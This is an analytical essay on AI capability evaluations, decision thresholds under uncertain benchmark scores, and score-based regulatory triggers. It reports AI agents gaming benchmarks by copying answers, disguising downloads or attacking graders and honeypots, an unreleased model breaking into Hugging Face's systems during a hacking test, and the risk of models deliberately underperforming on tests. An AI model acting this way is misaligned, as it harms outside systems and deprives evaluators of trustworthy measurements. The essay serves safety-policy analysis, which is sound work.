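Elicitation means getting a model's best performance in a test, for example by giving it a better harness or more attempts. OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic replaced its rule of setting aside 1% of compute for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make. More attempts can make a large difference. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at an exploit looks fairly harmless if testers run each task once, but an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance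 of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

Outsiders have a limited role in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request one. Reviewers see almost the whole report and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their comments but have no vote. It is unclear whether the November decision triggers such a review, because Anthropic based that decision on future models rather than on one that a report would cover.

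Google DeepMind's safety page promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment. OpenAI offered outsiders more access in November 2026, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who would work in a secure environment on its premises, examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Similar access would also help with disputed benchmark scores, because an outsider without transcripts can't tell whether an agent solved a task or copied the answer.

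### How OpenAI assessed Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this on expert judgment and a few days of test results, without waiting for confirmation. It tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal activity that didn't yet meet the stricter rules.

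OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. A perfect score does not show the upper limit of a model's ability, because the test has no harder tasks. OpenAI also suspected contamination, so the score was doubtful evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw it had never seen.

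OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

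OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it two days later with stronger safeguards and a *Safety overview* (2026). The newly discovered flaws were much better evidence than the perfect score, because nobody had published an answer that Astra could have memorized or looked up.

The new test was better suited to showing that Astra had the ability than to ruling it out. If Astra had failed all 20 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still have been as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI ran the test with the access it gives approved defenders, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. That was the right choice for a capability threshold, because an attacker may get around the restrictions.

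### When to act on an uncertain score

Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold. C_false is the cost of adding safeguards that the model didn't need. C_miss is the net cost of leaving out safeguards that it did need, after subtracting what they would have cost. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_false, and leaving them out has an expected cost of pC_miss. Adding them is therefore the better choice when

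p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

Suppose a model scores 80 on a test where a true score of 75 marks the threshold. Past audits suggest that such scores are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The corrected score is 70, so a developer who only subtracted the discount would leave the safeguards off. But 75 is just five-eighths of a standard deviation above 70. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 27% chance that the model is over the threshold, about three times the probability at which the developer should act.

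The table shows the lowest scores that call for safeguards in this example, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Probability at which to act | Corrected score at which to act | Reported score at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| 3 times | 25% | 69.6 | 79.6 |
| 10 times | 9% | 64.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 times | 1% | 56.4 | 66.4 |

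Subtracting the discount from a reported score and comparing the result with the threshold is the right rule only if a miss (leaving out safeguards that are needed) is as bad as a false alarm (adding safeguards that aren't). If a miss is ten times as bad, the developer should add safeguards at any reported score above about 74, so the safety margin happens to cancel the discount almost exactly. The developer doesn't need to know the exact ratio. At a reported score of 80, it should add safeguards if a miss is at least 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

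An audit can change the decision even if it leaves the corrected score at 70. If it reduced the standard deviation from 8 points to 3, the chance of being over the threshold would fall to about 5%, and the developer could reasonably leave the safeguards off. A discount based on other models' audits doesn't narrow the range in this way.

The range should usually be wider than the score's own error, because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to a dangerous ability. If the threshold of 75 has its own standard deviation of 6 points, the combined standard deviation is 10, and the chance of being over the threshold rises from 27% to 31%.

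Coding scores show the same effect with an uneven range. In the earlier worked example, an announced score of 84% had a central corrected value of 80% and a range of 60% to 89%. If the threshold were 85%, the upper half of that range would imply a roughly 22% chance that the model exceeded it. The lower half of the range is wider, but this does not reduce that chance.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

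A developer needs to know the most that the model could plausibly do to rule a capability out, and what the model has definitely done to rule it in. The same faults in a test therefore call for different corrections in each case.

| Problem | When ruling a capability out | When ruling it in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied answers | Remove only the passes it couldn't have earned by itself | Remove every copied pass |
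| Tests reject correct work | Count work that may be correct as a pass | Count it only after someone confirms it |
| Tests accept wrong work | Remove only the passes that someone has shown to be wrong | Remove every doubtful pass |
| Short time limits or a poor harness | Run the tests again under better conditions | Leave the score alone, because a success under poor conditions still counts |
| The model may be holding back | Use an upper bound | Leave the score alone |

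The choice of score can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If the threshold were 60% on SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 would fall far below it with its disqualified score of 32% but exceed it with its sealed score of 73%. The lower score is a cautious figure for proving an ability, but it would be reckless to use it to rule one out.

For the same reason, a safety team shouldn't rule out a capability based only on METR's 11-hour time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts cheating as failure.

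Low scores often result from problems that an audit for cheating would not find, such as overly strict tests and short time limits. If the threshold for a capability had been 75% on Terminal-Bench, a team testing GPT-5.4 under the standard time limits could have concluded that the model lacked the capability, then reversed that conclusion after longer limits and repaired tasks raised the score.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because a model that fails on purpose leaves no false passes to disqualify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also says this conclusion could be wrong if the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

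OpenAI made a serious mistake of this kind in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was already using on released products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. This was a miss in the formula's sense, because OpenAI had suitable protection available and didn't apply it.

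### Cheating as evidence of a dangerous ability

A pass that an auditor disqualifies can be the best evidence of a dangerous ability. Suppose an agent has to exploit a program but instead breaks into the server that grades its work. It shouldn't pass, because it hasn't solved the task, but breaking into a protected server is the kind of skill that a cybersecurity threshold covers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym when they compromised another company's systems. If evaluators counted those attempts as failures and looked no further, the score would understate the agents' hacking ability.

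OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test with decoys (honeypots) in the surrounding security infrastructure. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Since Astra is the better hacker, the test measures a model's inclination rather than its ability. Good behavior makes a model less likely to attack something by itself. It offers less protection against a person who gets around the model's refusals, so it isn't a reason to lower an estimate of the model's ability.

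Most cheating takes little hacking ability. Nearly all the attempts that Dreadnode flagged as cheating on Cybench involved a web search, which can turn up a published walkthrough. A safety team should therefore record whether an agent cheated, what barrier it got past, and how.

Web searches can still matter for other thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. An agent that finds scattered public instructions and combines them correctly may be giving that help. If evaluators blocked internet access to stop the agent from looking up answers, they would remove part of the ability they were trying to measure.

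### The cost of false alarms

OpenAI's response to the breach and to Astra's early results gives an idea of how much delay and expense acting involves. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Astra turned out to be over the threshold, but most of the delay and expense would have been the same if it hadn't been.

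Restricting access or pausing development can itself reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities. If the limits respond to a false alarm, they deprive defenders of a useful tool while doing little to hinder attackers. A pause can also let a less careful developer take the lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now rejects such an unconditional commitment, partly because the developers with the weakest protections could then set the pace.

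In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a certain level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought that level required them. It also found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over better ones, so a testing rule meant as a precaution can make the measurements worse.

False alarms may also reduce trust. A developer who always acted at a 27% chance would be wrong almost three times in four. After several false alarms, employees might treat a crossed threshold as a formality, and executives might raise the next threshold to avoid another delay. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is, but C_false should include it. If the effect tripled C_false in the worked example, the developer should act when the chance is at least 23%, so a 27% chance would still justify safeguards. If it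 quadrupled C_false, the minimum would be 29%, and a 27% chance would no longer justify them.

Developers can reduce the harm from a false alarm by describing accurately what they know. On August 7, OpenAI announced only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. That statement would still have been true if later tests had cleared Astra.

Developers can also decide on each safeguard separately, using its own C_false, which is much lower for monitoring than for halting development. A 5% chance that the model has reached the threshold may justify monitoring and restricted access, while a long halt needs stronger evidence. In the worked example, the chance is 27%, so the expected waste from safeguards is 73% of C_false, and an audit that settled the question would be worth up to that much. The developer can keep the safeguards on during the audit and remove them if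 the model is found to be below the threshold.

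## Regulatory triggers and official evaluations

A developer can change its own safeguards as soon as it learns that a score was wrong. A regulator has less freedom because it has to follow procedures set in advance and apply them equally to every company. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this problem so far by relying on measures other than benchmark scores. The EU, California and New York all use the amount of computation used to train a model, and the two states also use the developer's revenue. Of the three, only the EU's law also lets regulators use benchmark results to decide which models are covered.

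| Law | Compute threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold | Role of test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Can help bring a model under extra duties, but with no set number |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the stricter duties | Appear in the developer's own framework and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | $500 million for the stricter duties | Appear in the developer's own framework and reports |

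### What the laws in force use

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can judge using benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. It names no benchmark or passing score, but the European Commission can add benchmarks later.

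The Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data and compute, as well as "benchmarks and evaluations". The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so agent benchmarks could matter a good deal. According to recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, benchmarks used this way should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. Many raw scores would probably not meet that standard. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of 18 before sealing and last afterwards.

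The EU's voluntary general-purpose AI Code of Practice covers how developers manage risks once a model is in this class, but it doesn't determine which models belong there.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, and summarize the results of their risk assessments when they release a model.

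Because these developers must also comply with their frameworks, a score can indirectly have legal force. If a developer committed in its framework to stronger safeguards at 80% on a particular test, it would break the law if its model scored 84% and it did nothing. This gives developers a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks, and current frameworks mostly omit them.

New York's RAISE Act began with different triggers. The version the governor first signed defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state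 office will have the power to make rules under the Act. That office might be able to require corrections without new legislation.

### When a score changes after the decision

The European Commission's *Article 52* comes closest to a rule for corrected scores. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. An audit published after the designation would probably qualify, although the Commission might object that the leak it uncovered existed before the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

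A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has no such right. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but only when it notifies the Commission.

The Commission can act much sooner when a score was too low, because it can designate a model at any time, either by itself or after an alert from its scientific panel. An inflated score, by contrast, can leave a developer with at least six months of unnecessary duties. This difference is reasonable if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is worse than burdening a harmless one.

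The notification deadline is harder to apply to benchmark scores than to training compute. Developers have two weeks to give notice after a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after they learn that it will. Training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations on a definite date. But if a repaired benchmark later shows that a model had high-impact capabilities from the start, its developer may have missed the deadline before anyone knew the model met the condition.

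California requires developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but its rules on transparency reports do not similarly require them to correct a test result. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly reported a score of 87% would be protected if an audit later found 73%. It is less clear whether the developer could leave the old figure on its website.

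### Bans based on described abilities

Some lawmakers want to regulate models by their capabilities without naming a test to measure them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

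The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

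Leaving out numbers prevents a corrected score from automatically changing a model's legal status. But prosecutors would still need evidence that a model had one of the traits, and much of it would come from evaluations. One example is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. According to Reason, people could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

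An audit that lowers a model's score could strengthen the case against the model under this bill, because a prosecutor could cite cheating, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash's disguised download, as evidence that the model can deceive people.

Errors would also be harder to undo than under the EU's law. The bill provides for prison terms of up to 20 years and for the supervised destruction of superintelligent systems. If a developer destroyed a model because of an inflated result, correcting the result six months later would do little good. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer that relied on a low score might therefore have to show that it had no good reason to suspect the tests.

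### Four designs for a score-based trigger

Suppose a law adds duties for any model that scores at least 80% on a coding benchmark. Model A scores 87% at launch but 73% in a sealed rerun. Model B scores 74% at launch, then 84% after the maintainers repair tests that had rejected correct solutions.

| Design | Model A (87%, corrected to 73%) | Model B (74%, corrected to 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Has duties it shouldn't have until someone corrects the score | Escapes duties until someone corrects the score |
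| Rebuttable presumption | Has duties unless its developer proves the score is too high | Escapes duties, and its developer has no reason to look for errors |
| Range with a mandatory audit | An audit clears it | An audit brings it under the law |
| Official retest | A sealed retest clears it | A retest brings it under the law only if the agency also repairs the tests |

A fixed score cutoff is the easiest trigger to write into law, but it goes out of date the fastest. The law would have to name an exact version of the benchmark, since Fable 5's scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench differ by 50 points. Even then, the cutoff might not separate models for long. The lowest score among the 11 systems tested on SWE-Bench Pro V2 was 87.2%, so a cutoff of 80% would cover them all. Most legislatures also take longer to amend a statute than OpenAI took to abandon SWE-bench Verified (18 months)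 or SWE-Bench Pro (five months).

A score of 80% would create a rebuttable presumption, as 10^25 training operations do in the EU. The developer would have to show that the score was misleading, which makes sense because it has the transcripts and can rerun the model. The law would need to specify what evidence counts, because a developer seeking an exemption would prefer to submit a disqualified score, which can be far lower than the sealed one. The presumption would not cover Model B unless regulators could also designate models below the cutoff, as the European Commission can.

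Requiring an audit whenever a score falls within a set range would deal with both models. The range should be wider when the developer tested less carefully. If a developer tests its own model with the answers reachable, the transcripts unreviewed and the original grader, the earlier ranges for uncorrected scores imply that the correct figure could plausibly be on either side of 80% for any announced score from about 72% to 96%. Sealing the containers, reviewing the transcripts and repairing the grader would shrink that range to about 78% to 87%. Developers could therefore avoid many audits by running better tests.

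An official retest uses the same harness and settings for every model, but it doesn't remove chance or grader errors. On a benchmark of 731 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 79% has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 80% or more. If the agency used Model B's original tests, it would get roughly the same 74% as the developer.

It is probably best to require audits within a range and save official retests for disputed audits and results close to the cutoff. Corrections should change a developer's duties only from the date they are confirmed. Model A's developer would then stop owing the extra duties, and Model B's developer would get a short period to comply. Model B's developer would face no penalty for the earlier months unless it had known about the error and not disclosed it. Monitoring and other cheap safeguards could apply during the audit, because they are worth adopting even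 when the probability of danger is fairly low.

### High scores for customers and low scores for regulators

Developers already have a strong incentive to publish high scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model. A regulatory trigger based on scores would also give developers an incentive to show regulators low scores.

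Without falsifying anything, a developer could run the model at maximum effort for the launch announcement and at a lower setting, with a short time limit, for the official report. For a model close to the cutoff, the choice of setup could decide whether the law applied.

Score-based triggers would also make caveats more useful to developers. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 put an asterisk on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, noting that labs had seen evidence of memorization. Such a note does little harm in a sales document, but under a score-based trigger a developer could cite the same evidence to ask for an exemption.

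Regulators could make these two incentives work against each other by using the highest score a developer publishes anywhere for a model. Model A's developer could still argue that the right figure was 73%, but only if it stopped advertising 87%. This would discourage developers from exaggerating to customers or understating results to regulators.

A developer might respond by publishing no score, or only results from a private benchmark. It could also publish a modest score with a basic harness and let customers build a better one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't count companies as frontier developers if they only build applications on other developers' models. If such a company raised Model B's score to 84% with a better harness, that law wouldn't require it to report the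 result. A score-based trigger would therefore have to require every covered developer to run the specified test, and let the regulator consider results from outsiders.

Outsiders also have incentives that can bias an audit. A rival would gain if the audit put a competitor's model over the cutoff, so it would have little reason to look for leaks that had inflated the score. Regulators should therefore accept evidence from rivals but confirm it before acting.

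### What developers should have to report

Nobody can correct a score without knowing how the developer produced it. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. It had to learn this from transcripts because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting. Public transcripts also let outsiders later measure how much agents had gained from the project-history leak in SWE-bench.

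A useful reporting duty would cover:

- **Settings.** The benchmark version, harness, prompt, effort level, time and memory limits, network access and number of attempts.
- **Results for each task.** These let others recalculate the score when someone finds a faulty task. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders couldn't use them to correct other models' scores.
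- **Transcripts.** Regulators and licensed auditors should get all of them. The public could get a representative sample, as CAISI suggests for tests with secret tasks.
- **Known problems.** These include leaks, signs of memorization and confirmed cheating, even if the developer has not yet worked out their effect on the score.
- **Corrections.** The developer should publish the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change.

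The last duty would have covered the unexplained drop in IQuest-Coder-V1's published score. Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline, since California already sets the same deadline for changes to safety frameworks. To avoid notices about trivial changes, the duty could apply only when a score moves by more than about three points or crosses a legal cutoff. It must also cover upward corrections, because a developer near a cutoff has little reason to volunteer them.

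Full publication is sometimes a mistake, because transcripts of a hacking test may contain working exploits and other records may reveal trade secrets. California lets developers remove such material from published documents but makes them keep the complete version for five years. If the same rule covered transcripts, an auditor could reexamine an old score when someone discovered a new kind of leak. California also requires public reports where the EU mostly requires disclosure to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). For benchmark evidence, it makes sense to publish settings and scores and share sensitive transcripts confidentially with regulators.

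### Who could run the retests

CAISI's and AISI's reviews of cheating show that both can run and review agent tests on a fairly large scale. CAISI's number of runs on SWE-bench Verified alone would have been enough to test three models on the whole public set of SWE-Bench Pro. CAISI now plans to run coding tests entirely offline and to limit internet access in cyber tests to package downloads and approved sites, which is close to what a sealed retest needs.

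The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It will probably need outside help both to build good tests and to run them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, for example, turned to an outside researcher for *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025).

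Speed may be a bigger problem than scale. In September 2026, four large developers released models within about a week. An agency that needed two weeks for each retest would finish the last one two months later, when some of the models might already have successors.

Agencies could save time by retesting a random sample of tasks. For Model A, 40 tasks in a sealed container would usually be enough to show that 87% was too high. About 160 tasks would put its corrected score of 73% two standard errors below the 80% cutoff. Model B's corrected score is closer to the cutoff, so it would need about 340 tasks, or nearly half the benchmark. Agencies could therefore spend most of their effort on the few models near the cutoff.

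Private auditors could do more of it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill, proposes licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit developers. The draft would also have CAISI catalog existing metrics and test how well they work. Such testing could catch Model B's faulty tests. But CAISI would assess AI systems using information that is public or that developers provide voluntarily. A developer that expects a retest to raise its score might not cooperate, so a legal trigger would need to include a right of access.

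Official tests can also be wrong, as CAISI's missing Cybench rule and AISI's accidentally impossible task showed. Both agencies disclosed these mistakes, which is a good reason to trust them more. But developers should still be able to see the transcripts of an official retest and appeal the result, and the agency should have to reopen a result when someone finds a fault that could have made it too low. NIST (2025) also warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat, so even a testing protocol that works now will need to be checked again next year.

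### The case for keeping compute triggers

Auditing a benchmark cannot change how much compute a developer used, so Models A and B would have the same legal status before and after their scores were corrected. Their developers could have worked out that status before training began. Under California's law, a state department will review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Benchmark scores do badly on the first two criteria, and on the third unless developers release much more information than they do now.

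Compute is still a crude measure of danger. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the two states', so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside both state laws. Better training methods let developers get more ability from the same compute, so the EU's law lets the Commission change the threshold. These laws count only training compute, so they miss improvements from a better harness or more attempts.

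Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and get similar abilities with far less compute. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the final definition of a frontier model uses only the 10^26 compute threshold. Revenue tests similarly leave out small companies. California's legislature acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

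These faults are a good reason to add other triggers, but not to replace compute with scores. Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers must run tests and report the results, so that no developer escapes scrutiny because of a low score. A score in the audit range can then prompt a closer look, even at a distilled model that used too little compute to meet the threshold.
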